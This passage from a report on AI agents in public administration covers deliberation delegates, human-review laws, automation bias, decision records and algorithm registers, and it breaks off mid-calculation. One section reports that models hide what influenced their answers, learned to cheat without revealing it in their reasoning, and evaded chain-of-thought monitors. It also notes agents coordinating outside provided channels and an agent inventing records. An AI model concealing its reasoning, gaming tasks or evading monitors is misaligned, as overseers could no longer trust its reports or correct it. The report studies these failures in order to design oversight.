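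*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberation by users' AI agents on a public website. Each agent interviews its user and stores what it learns in a text file. At intervals the user chooses, the agent looks through the open debates and joins those where it judges that it knows the user well enough. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The user can correct any of this later, and a weekly email points to the action most likely to have misrepresented them.

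Opinions that the agents wrote by themselves were more alike than those written after an interview on the topic. Average similarity was 0.745 without an interview and 0.649 with one, on a scale where 1 means the closest match in meaning. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote by themselves opened with the same phrase. Longer user profiles did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview, but it suggests that the model's own view of a topic partly replaces the user's.

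Users rarely noticed or minded, and only eight of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion ever revised one. Correcting an agent's stored profile affects future debates but not the opinions the agent has already submitted. The winning statements also tended to be vague. Two AI judges gave them 2.2 and 1.5 out of five for how directly a policymaker could act on them.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well models could use a person's written opinion to predict how that person would rate a summary of the debate. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings never exceeded 0.4, so the predictions accounted for at most about 16% of the variation in the ratings. A small model trained on thousands of such ratings reached about 0.48.

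Flechtner uses a stricter test, the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for citizens' assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank several policies. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate how similar their considerations are and how similar their preferences are. The index is

1 − 2 × (average difference between the two similarities)

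If two people's considerations correlate at 0.8 and their preferences at 0.5, the difference is 0.3 and the index for that pair is 0.4. People can disagree about the policy and still score highly if their disagreement follows from the reasons they give. Kreia Umbelino and Veri, whom Flechtner cites, compared 54 models with 526 citizens who had taken part in assemblies. The citizens averaged 0.34 and the models 0.18, although more than half of the models scored about as well as the average citizen.

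Flechtner also had groups of five models debate topics from real assemblies. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but the models' starting views were only a third as diverse. People's views moved closer together as they talked, while the models' views moved slightly apart. In a small pilot, Flechtner gave the models profiles based on the views of real assembly members. This made their starting views more diverse than people's, but the index did not improve. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

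This evidence is discouraging for delegates that act alone. The Habermas Machine can work with poor predictions because people vote afterwards, whereas a delegate's error stands unless its owner finds it. A delegate would be more useful if it told its owner about relevant debates and drafted opinions for the owner to approve, though this would save less time.

### How a minority view disappears

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also compared how well summaries by 18 models covered different opinions. When the models summarized 1,000 opinions on a question about tariffs, they covered the views of people who considered themselves a minority less well than everyone else's. The gap reached 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, slightly more than the difference in overall quality between the best and worst models (0.07). On an open question about how AI changes people's lives, the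 gap was about 0.02. It almost vanished when the researchers formed groups of similar size at random. A model did the scoring, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the direction was consistent.

Tessler and colleagues found the opposite for revised statements. People with the less common view made up 29% of a group on average. Their view had a weight of 29% in the first statement and 36% in the statement revised after critiques. The difference probably arises because participants in the Habermas Machine read the draft and object to it, while a summary of 1,000 comments usually goes straight to an official.

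Even a procedure with critiques can miss the people a decision affects most. Suppose a town asks 100 residents about closing Market Street to cars. Eight of them cannot walk far and can reach the clinic on that street only by car. The system proposes two statements, and this many residents agree with each:

| Statement | The other 92 residents | The 8 who need a car | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Close the street to all cars | 84 | 0 | 84 |
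| B: Close it, but let cars with disabled passengers through | 74 | 8 | 82 |

Statement A has the most support, and it would pass Bowling Green's 80% threshold even though none of the eight accept it. A also wins under the Schulze method if at least 51 residents rank it above B. The town council then reads that 84% of residents want a car-free street, and the clinic is no longer part of the discussion.

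The critique stage helps only if one of the eight is there to write a critique. If the town divides residents into random groups of five, the chance that a group includes at least one of them is about

1 − 0.92⁵ ≈ 34%

so roughly two-thirds of the groups would discuss the street without anybody who needs a car. In a random assembly of 29 people, the chance is about 91%.

Polis looks for statements with support in every group, but it groups people by how they vote. If the eight vote like their neighbours on parks and restaurants, the software will not treat them as a separate group. Reporting their answers separately would show that none of them support A, but an anonymous consultation can do this only if it asks participants about disability.

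Chooi and colleagues propose a more general protection, the proportional veto core. Under this rule, a group of 8% of participants can block a statement if all its members prefer the same alternatives to it, and these make up more than 92% of all alternatives. Suppose the model writes 100 statements and only five of them ban all cars. The eight residents prefer the other 95, so they can block all five. But if 50 of the statements ban all cars, the eight can block at most the seven they like least, and another version of A may win. The protection therefore depends on what the model tends to write, and Chooi and colleagues stress that the mix of statements must be acceptable to the participants.

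### Whether this gives citizens more say

Such systems add input legitimacy only if citizens gain influence over decisions. Bowling Green heard from far more people than a town hall meeting could, including some who would have struggled to take part in English. But they were all volunteers, and even a large group of volunteers can differ from the population in age, income or political interest.

Snohomish County in Washington State invited thousands of residents by letter, selected 29 who reflected the county's population, and paid each $500, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). Over three weekends, they studied how the county should use AI and wrote 35 recommendations. Some arrived wanting no AI in government. A group of 29 is small, but the payment makes it easier for someone with two jobs to attend, and the participants had time to learn from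 one another.

Whoever chooses the question for a deliberation influences its outcome. Researchers testing the Habermas Machine had a language model generate questions and removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. This was reasonable in an experiment, but a government that did the same could avoid its most divisive decisions. A question about how to redesign Market Street assumes that the town will redesign it. Bowling Green's open question gave residents more freedom. Moats and Ganguly (2025) reviewed ten projects that OpenAI funded to involve the public in AI, in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They found several shared assumptions that the project teams seldom discussed, and encourage other forms of participation, perhaps from outside the technology industry.

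The weakest point in all these cases is officials' duty to respond to the result. Snohomish's council members say they will take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law, but the recommendations are not binding. A US agency that proposes a rule must answer significant objections, and a court can enforce this. A county could accept a similar duty by promising, before the consultation starts, to publish which recommendations it accepts, which it rejects and why. In the Market Street example, the council should also have to answer the eight residents directly, because the 84% figure does not show their objection. Without such a duty, officials can build the restaurants everybody likes and ignore the other recommendations, while still announcing that 8,000 people took part.

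## Laws that require a human to review the decision

When someone is refused housing benefit, an AI agent may have prepared the letter. Human review is the most common legal protection in such cases. Canada and the European Union require it in different forms, the United Kingdom has recently loosened its rules, and Singapore has published guidance specifically on AI agents. All four approaches rely on a person to notice the software's mistakes.

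### Canada's four levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019. It is an internal government policy that binds federal departments, not an act of parliament. Before a department puts a system into service, it must publish an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system on one of four levels. In the April 2023 wording of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the duties rise with the level:

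| Level | Expected impact of the decision | Human part in each decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | None required | No approval required |
| II | Moderate, likely reversible | None required | No approval required |
| III | High, hard to reverse | Set points of intervention, and a person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | Very high, irreversible | Same as level III | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

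The department works out the level itself with a questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points and 41 questions about safeguards up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the safeguard points deducts 15% from its risk score. Take a system with 90 risk points. Its score is

90 ÷ 169 ≈ 53%

which puts it on level III. With the deduction, the score becomes

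0.85 × 90 ÷ 169 ≈ 45%

and the system drops to level II, where no official has to make the final decision. That may be reasonable if the other safeguards work. But departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so ignorance of a risk can lower the level too.

The directive is broad enough to cover many AI agents. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies to systems that only summarise a file, score an applicant or recommend a result, even if an officer makes the decision. The directive would therefore cover an agent that reads payslips for an official. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that it may also extend to agents that delegate or transact. The guide excludes systems that merely automate calculations, and a department might have tried to describe Robodebt's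 averaging that way. The Canada Revenue Agency is exempt under its own statute.

The government amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a draft from the preceding review, proposed that departments document complaints and human overrides and use them to find and correct faults. An official's correction to one person's file could then also help later applicants.

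### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, give her view and contest the decision. In the third, which matters most for public authorities, the authorising law has to provide suitable safeguards. German administrative law, for example, allows a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has no discretion.

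An authority can avoid Article 22 by giving an official a real part in the decision. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority, recommends examining the official's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An official who must sign two hundred files by the end of the day has the authority and probably the competence to review them, but lacks the capacity because there isn't enough time. The Dutch data protection authority's 2025 guidance also requires assessors to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs (Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*).

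The Court of Justice of the EU narrowed this loophole in December 2023. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under SCHUFA's interpretation, the woman would have had no real protection, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it.

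The same reasoning could apply to an agent that recommends refusing a benefit. If officials almost always adopt its recommendations, the recommendation may legally count as the decision, even if an official signs the letter. But the court did not specify how strong the reliance has to be. Its case also concerned two separate companies, so it is less certain how the ruling applies to an agent and an official in the same authority.

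### The AI Act's Articles 14 and 86

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to systems the Act classifies as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets essential benefits, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It does not include public procurement or building permits in general. The Act also exempts some listed systems that only prepare an assessment, unless they profile people, so its scope is narrower than that of Canada's directive.

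Article 14 does not require a person to review every decision. Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to spot faults;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system.

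The AI Act requires two people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. It also requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* contrasts this duty with the GDPR's more general demand for meaningful participation.

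Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, if an authority relies on a high-risk system's output for a decision that an applicant believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can demand an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions that an official made with the system's help, whereas the GDPR's right to an explanation is clearest for decisions without meaningful human involvement. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that a woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to learn which procedure and principles had actually determined the result.

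Few of the AI Act's duties on human oversight apply yet. A law of July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems already in use. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is outside the chapter with the postponed duties but depends on that chapter's classification, so a claimant probably cannot rely on it before December 2027.

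| | Canada's directive (2023 wording) | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Software makes or supports an administrative decision | A decision with serious effects and no meaningful human involvement | A system on the high-risk list |
| What the person does | Makes the final decision at levels III and IV | Intervenes when the applicant asks, or as the authorising law provides | Oversees the system, with the ability to override and stop it |
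| What the applicant gets | An explanation of a refusal at the higher levels, and any available recourse | A chance to give her view and contest the decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Late 2026 | In force, as amended in 2025 | In force since 2018 | Article 14 postponed, Article 86 uncertain |

### Britain's loosening and Singapore's checkpoints

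The United Kingdom kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The Act allows most solely automated decisions by default, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them comment on them, contest them and obtain human intervention, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) explains. Human review therefore comes later than under Canada's upper levels, and only for people who ask. It could miss many who need it, like the Robodebt recipients who never answered their letters.

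ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance from the British data protection regulator, distinguishes this intervention after a decision from human involvement while the organisation is making it. If that involvement is meaningful, the decision is no longer solely automated and these safeguards don't apply. This gives an office a reason to have an official sign every decision and to call that meaningful involvement. Ben Wagner calls this "quasi-automation", and critics of the British reform expect it to become more common. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a guide from London's local government technology office and a law firm, says that review must be timely, meaningful and competent. The Act lets ministers specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so they could rule out quasi-automation or allow more of it.

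Singapore's digital ministry launched a framework for agentic AI in January 2026 (MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*). It is guidance for organisations and has no legal force. According to FutureCIO, it advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy, tools and access to data beforehand, and to define significant checkpoints at which a person has to approve the next step. A benefits agent could then search the registers alone but would need approval before it refused a claim or took money back. Checkpoints suit agents better than a signature at the end, because the official sees the case before the harmful step. Their effect still depends on what the official does at the checkpoint, and the Singaporean regulator warns that people may trust a system too much after it has performed well for a while (Fintech News Singapore).

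### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the American technology policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for such oversight. He found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies may even cause harm, because they make a flawed system look acceptable and shift the blame for its errors to the official who was supposed to catch them.

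*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three Dutch experiments. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after receiving advice, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that conflicted with other information. In the first experiment, 605 people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second, with 904 people, confirmed this but found that participants followed advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. In the third, 1,345 civil servants neither followed the algorithm more readily nor favoured advice that matched the stereotype. This experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits affair, which may have made officials more alert to discrimination.

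Human reviewers can fail by deferring to a machine or by agreeing with it selectively. Reviewers who defer approve whatever appears on the screen, so more time and training might help. Reviewers who agree selectively do overrule the system, but more readily for some applicants than for others. The total number of overrides would look acceptable, so the office would discover the problem only by comparing overrides across groups. Selective agreement also occurs outside laboratories. The economist Alex Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode a recommendation to release defendants without cash bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores.

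More recent experiments have found that people often defer to AI advice. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues had 1,400 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose between job applicants. Without AI advice, participants selected applicants of different races at equal rates, but when a simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured it too in up to 90% of cases.

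Expertise offers limited protection against relying too much on AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a test of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Their diagnostic accuracy was about 85% when a chatbot's advice contained no errors and about 73% when some of it was wrong. The sample is small, but the doctors had the training that laws on oversight call for. None of these results contradicts the Dutch finding, which compared trust in a machine with trust in a human expert, because people may rely too much on both.

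There is less evidence on agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its programming agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they seem to have moved from approving each step to watching for problems. Programmers can do that fairly well because faulty code often fails visibly, whereas a wrongly refused benefit claim looks the same on the screen as a correctly refused one.

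### One minute per case

Volume can defeat even a careful reviewer. If an office decides 2,000 cases a day and has five reviewers who each work seven hours, the time for each case is

5 × 7 × 60 ÷ 2,000 = 1.05 minutes

without breaks. If the agent took twenty steps, the reviewer has about three seconds to check each one. A proper review of ten minutes per case would require 48 reviewers, which would probably use up whatever the office hoped to save.

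A more accurate agent also makes the reviewer's job harder, because few people stay attentive when errors are rare. Each of the five reviewers sees 400 cases a day. If the agent is right 99% of the time, it gets four of those wrong, and a reviewer who approves everything without reading is also right 99% of the time. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor describes advisers who had the power to override a system but too much work and too little training to use it. In Poland, job centre staff could change the category that software assigned to an unemployed person, but they did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

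The file itself may mislead the reviewer. An agent selects which registers to search, which discrepancies to pursue and which documents to mention in its summary. If it overlooked the letter explaining why the cleaner's wages fell sharply in March, the summary will still be consistent and the proposed refusal will still follow from it. To find the mistake, the official would have to open the original documents, which takes more than a minute.

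In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible results when designers have already settled the objectives, data and trade-offs. A reviewer looking at a single file can correct a miscounted payslip but cannot tell that the agent's target favours speed over accuracy. Santoro proposes that officials set limits beforehand, including what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone and when someone must shut it down. His article is an opinion piece without data, but Robodebt supports his point because its manual step left the policy of averaging in place.

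Reviewers would do more good if they spent more time on refusals than on approvals. If 300 of the 2,000 decisions are refusals, the five reviewers could spend seven minutes on each one. The office would then have to check a sample of the approvals, since approving too small an amount also harms the claimant.

An office can also measure whether its reviewers find errors. A checklist from the EDPS (2026), the EU's data protection supervisor, recommends tracking the error detection rate and the frequency of overrides. Neither number is enough alone, because rare overrides could indicate an excellent agent or bored reviewers. Suppose the office secretly inserts test files with known errors and the reviewers catch 40% of them, while they override 1% of real cases. If the real errors are about as hard to spot and every override is correct, the agent's error rate is

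1% ÷ 0.40 = 2.5%

and the reviewers miss the other 1.5%, or 30 wrong decisions a day. ICO's *Human review* similarly advises organisations to log overrides with the reviewers' reasons and to test the process on a sample of decisions.

The signature of the official with two hundred files therefore changes less than lawmakers assumed. It identifies who must answer for the decision, which is useful if that person had the time and information to decide otherwise. An official who lacked either mainly takes the blame for choices that managers and designers made.

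### Oversight inside the agency

Schmitz and colleagues propose changing the organisation around the reviewer. The German agencies whose officials they interviewed had separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could often veto a project. Staff called their relations with these units adversarial, and some admitted to "self-censorship", trimming a project before the units saw it. Only one of the six officials knew of a body in their own organisation with formal authority over AI. The separate units can examine a new project, but they cannot keep up with an agent that takes thousands of actions a day across several departments.

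They therefore want central coordination, with the departments that use the agents doing much of the daily supervision. Specialists would test the systems before use and audit them periodically. Caseworkers would monitor what the agent does, since they know what a plausible income record looks like. Some central oversight would remain, because caseworkers who work with an agent every day may adapt their own judgment to it.

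They recommend separate software tools for technical teams and subject experts, with screens designed with the officials who will use them. A caseworker can do little with a model's confidence score but could act on a notice that the agent found no payslip for March. The tools also have to allow for old computer systems and paper files, and pass the case to a person when the record of the agent's steps is incomplete.

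The proposal is sensible but untested, and it may be hard to carry out. In the interviews, officials complained that their colleagues had high workloads and few digital skills, and saw overseeing imperfect tools as a burden. If an agency gives caseworkers this responsibility without reducing their other work, it will repeat the one-minute review in another department and make the caseworkers easier to blame.

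The Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, offers more practical instructions for American state and local agencies. Its *Responsible Agentic AI Playbook* (Cressman, 2026) sets out four principles: define a clear purpose and measure success, provide oversight and ownership, minimise known risks, and create an accessible audit trail. The playbook also links types of change to a review path, which addresses the German agencies' habit of stopping oversight after approval. It is written for people who build agents for non-experts, not for organisations that buy a general-purpose chatbot for their staff.

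The playbook is voluntary, and its goals are flexible. A small team that cannot meet them all should focus on the ones that matter most for its agent's risks, document what it has left out and why, and plan to meet the remaining goals later. This is realistic, but it does not protect a claimant if the team has left out the audit trail for her case.

Green would require an agency, before it uses an algorithm, to justify the use and show by experiment that its form of human oversight works. A democratic body would then have to approve the plan. To test oversight of a benefits agent, the office could give reviewers a few hundred old files in which appeals have since established the correct result, and allow the same minute per file that they would have in practice. The test would take a few days of staff time. These files would all come from people who appealed, so the office should add files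 from people who never did, after experienced caseworkers have worked out the right answers without seeing the agent's.

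## What transparency and adaptivity take in practice

A reviewer can correct a claimant's file only if the office has recorded how its agents handled it. To prevent the same mistake in later claims, the office must also change the rule, software or instruction that caused it. The cases differ widely in what offices record and what they change.

### Openness about the system, one decision and the results

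A benefits office can disclose what software it uses, how it decided a particular claim, or how its decisions turn out overall. The cleaner with two part-time jobs mainly needs to understand the decision on her own claim. Auditors and journalists need the overall results, because a decision that looks fine by itself may be part of a pattern of errors.

| Openness about | A case that offers it | A case that lacks it |
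|---|---|---|
| The system | Canadian departments publish an impact assessment before they put a system into service | Albania has not explained how software would score bids |
| One decision | American agencies must answer significant objections to a rule in writing | Robodebt's notices gave a total without the calculation |
| Overall results | Anthropic published its shop's losses and its agents' blunders | The only results from the United Arab Emirates come from the officials in charge |

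Other cases offer part of this. Estonia's planned mandates would let an office find out who authorised an agent's actions, but they do not cover how the office reaches its own decision. Residents of Bowling Green can read what their neighbours agreed on, but it is hard to trace any county decision back to it. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, even the officials were not shown the reasons for the risk scores they saw.

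### A decision record for one housing benefit claim

Suppose three agents handle the cleaner's claim. One reads her documents, another checks them against public registers, and a third applies the income rule and drafts the decision for an official to approve. The office's record of the case might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Housing benefit, received 3 April, decided 9 April |
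| Rule | Income rule, version 12, in force since 1 January: average monthly income from January to March may not exceed €1,750 |
| Software | Intake agent 2.3, checking agent 1.8, drafting agent 3.1, all on the same language model, version of 14 February |
| Documents | Application form, lease and five payslips |
| Intake agent | Recorded €1,000 a month from employer A, and €820 from employer B for January and February. Marked B's March payslip as missing |
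| Checking agent | Found no March figure from B in the tax register. Entered €820 as an estimate. Confirmed that the adult son had moved out |
| Drafting agent | Received €1,820 for each month, without the word "estimate". Calculated an average of €1,820 and proposed a refusal |
| Human review | A. Berg read the summary, opened no original documents, and approved the refusal after 55 seconds |
| Reasons sent | Average income of €1,820 is above the limit of €1,750, with the amount for each month and employer |
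| Objection | Possible until 21 May, to an official who did not handle the claim |
| Later changes | None. The office adds corrections with a date and a name, and keeps the original entries |

Employer B had cut her hours in March, and she earned only €310 there. Her true average was

(€1,820 + €1,820 + €1,310) ÷ 3 = €1,650

so the office should have granted the benefit. She can see the mistake in the letter, because it gives a March wage that she never received. The rest of the record helps the office. The checking agent's estimate was a sensible placeholder, and the drafting agent's arithmetic was right, but the warning disappeared when one agent passed the figure to the other. The office can now search for every other claim in which that happened.

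TechTarget's *AI decision trails are the new audit trail*, an article for technology managers, recommends keeping a record of the evidence, instructions, human changes and approvals behind an AI decision, as well as any signs of uncertainty. Few offices may be able to produce all of this. Jason Truppi, a former FBI agent who now runs a company, writes in a FedScoop opinion piece, *Agentic AI is coming to government faster than its guardrails*, that most agencies cannot consistently reconstruct how an AI system reached an output, which data it accessed and which permissions it used. He does not give a count of these agencies.

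An agent can invent entries, as the shop agent did, so software outside the agents should write the record, and nobody who administers the agents should be able to edit it. The office also has to keep the old versions of the rule and the model for as long as people can appeal, so that a reviewer can run the case again.

### What public registers contain

Openness about systems has made the most visible progress, through public registers of algorithms. In 2021 the British government published the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template in which public bodies describe how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them added by departments in the previous twelve months. A 2026 article on an OECD website, *Designing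 transparency for government AI*, gives a total of 125. The newest count, 136 records from 73 public bodies, comes from a private compilation, Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*.

The British duty covers central departments and, in stages, the public bodies attached to them. Departments met a promise to publish records of their own known tools by the end of 2025, but that promise did not cover the attached bodies. Councils and the rest of the public sector are only encouraged to publish records. Even within a department, the duty applies only to tools that "significantly influence decisions or interact with the public", according to a ministerial answer from February (Murray (2026), in *Government Departments*). A department that regards its file-summarising agent as just a convenience might conclude that it need not publish a record of it.

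The Dutch register is much larger. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 descriptions the previous July. The descriptions include 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others, so more than half fall outside the two categories that matter most to citizens. Amsterdam had published 69 descriptions, while many of the country's 342 municipalities had published none.

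Nobody knows how complete the Dutch algorithm register is. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found 433 AI systems in 70 organisations, with only 5% of the systems in the register, and concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk. In a 2025 letter to parliament, the Dutch government reported that the tax authority had 84 impactful algorithms and had so far published 35 descriptions. The agency that now pays childcare benefit would not register its algorithms until 2026. In March 2026 the data protection authority was still concerned about the lack of progress, and found that organisations often label AI systems as mere algorithms (MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026)). It has called for registration to become mandatory for government bodies (PONT Data&Privacy's *Algoritmeregistratie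 in Nederland moet beter*).

Even a complete register would leave a good deal out. Since 2018, the Dutch probation service has used an algorithm called OxRec to estimate whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend. Judges use its reports when deciding on sentences and early release. According to DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026), the service used the algorithm in some 44,000 cases a year, and the formulas for suspects and convicted people had been swapped from the start. The justice inspectorate calculated that this led the service to misjudge the risk in about a quarter of recommendations (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026)).

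An entry in the Algorithm Register gives a tool's purpose, its status, the date of the last change and any impact assessment. An entry for OxRec could have been accurate on all of these while the formulas were swapped. Regularly comparing OxRec's predictions with what people later did might have exposed the fault years earlier.

### Why an agent's own explanation is weak evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an office could store that text as the explanation of a decision. But like the logs that the Agentic State proposes, the text can leave out what changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic's researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Similarly, an agent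 might be influenced by a claimant's surname but mention only the income limit in its reasoning.

The written reasoning is still useful as a warning of misbehaviour. In other experiments from 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that a monitor caught more cheating on programming tasks when it could read a model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions. But when they penalised a model during training for reasoning about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that reading a model's reasoning had become a less reliable way to detect misbehaviour. Agents have also coordinated with one another outside the channels provided for them, so even a complete log of those channels may omit something important.

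A record should therefore be based on what other software can observe, such as which documents an agent opened, which registers it searched and which figures it passed on. To find out whether the surname mattered, a tester can change it and run the file again, as Caputo suggests for disability claims. An agent can give different answers for identical files, so the tester would need perhaps twenty runs with each surname, all on the same version of the model.

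### Privacy, trade secrets and gaming

The record of the cleaner's claim contains her wages, her son's move and her employer's late filing. She and anyone who reviews the decision should see all of it, apart from private details of other people that did not affect the result. The public needs only totals, and in a small town even totals can identify someone if the office breaks them down by both nationality and type of claim.

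The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets public bodies withhold information that could endanger safety, hamper law enforcement, harm commercial interests or help people game a process. The commercial exception is reasonable for the internal design of a supplier's model, but much less so for the office's own instructions to the agent, its test results or its reading of the law. The office can secure the right to publish those in the purchase contract.

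Publishing the rules that select claims for a closer look makes them easier to game. If an office announces that it checks everyone whose wages fell by more than 30%, a cheat will report a fall of 29%. Publishing eligibility rules doesn't create this problem, since a person who learns the income limit and stays below it is doing what the law allows. But keeping selection rules secret prevents people from objecting to them. The Dutch tax authority's risk model used nationality to help select claims for checks, and applicants could not object while they did not know this.

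An overseer can examine secret material without publishing it. In one version, which Forethought calls structured transparency, an institution deposits its internal records in a secure environment, where AI systems compare them with its public statements. The overseer receives the findings but not the underlying data, and people investigate the serious discrepancies. In Robodebt, such a system might have flagged that the welfare department was defending income averaging in public while its files contained legal advice against it. Forethought thinks current models could make the basic comparison fairly reliably, but wider access to records may need new laws. It also warns that an institution could doctor the records it deposits, and that false alarms could damage a department's reputation.

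### From noticing an error to checking the repair

To adapt, an office has to detect that something is wrong, diagnose the cause, get authority for a change, make the change and check whether it worked. Anthropic and Andon Labs did all of this with their shop within months. It helped that losses appeared in the accounts and that the two companies could decide everything themselves. Plenty of people detected problems with Robodebt, and tribunal members had diagnosed the fault by early 2017, but nobody with the authority to stop income averaging did so until 2019.

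An office can learn of some errors from appeals and complaints, but only those that affect people who complain. It can find the others by auditing random files, running secret test cases and comparing decisions with later events. Human review also helps if the office studies the decisions its reviewers overrule.

Finding the cause of an error depends on good records. If wrong refusals begin the day after a model update, staff can use the recorded version numbers to connect the two. The fault may also originate outside the office that first notices it. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) points out that many agents may share one underlying model, so a single weakness can affect all of them. If the housing benefit and licensing offices use the same model, an error in housing benefit is a reason to check licensing too.

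Who may make a change depends on what the office wants to change. If an agent reads 3/4 on a payslip as the fourth of March when the date is the third of April, that is an error, and the manager of the service should be able to fix it the same day. The income limit is policy, and only parliament, or a minister it has authorised, may change it. Many cases lie between the two. Suppose an agent used to count a 40% fall in wages as hardship but accepts 30% after an update. The text of the law is the same, but more people now qualify, so the office has changed its policy even if nobody meant to. An official responsible for the policy should make that choice and publish it.

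The distinction also explains why some slow changes are acceptable. The EPA took three years over one air quality number partly because people were allowed to argue about the policy. Stopping Robodebt's averaging needed no such debate, but technicians could not have repaired the Dutch all-or-nothing rule. The Agentic State's proposal to manage by outcomes makes the distinction less clear when it lets agents adjust thresholds themselves.

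Changing a system often means stopping it first. The Dutch probation service agreed to pause OxRec after consulting prosecutors, the courts and the prison service, which all rely on its advice, and the government wants to resume use once every improvement is in place. Stopping would be harder for an office with no staff left who can assess cases by hand, or for a minister whose government judges him on how quickly he adopts AI.

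The office can check a repair by running the old and new versions on the same past files, then auditing new decisions. Forethought also imagines "charter tech", software that would forecast how people will respond to a proposed rule and look for ways to abuse it. Fraudsters could use the same software to find loopholes, so its benefit to a ministry depends heavily on who else has it.

### An audit that misses a doubling of errors

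Suppose an office makes 100,000 decisions a month and its error rate rises from 1% to 2%. The number of wrong decisions goes from

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 to 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000

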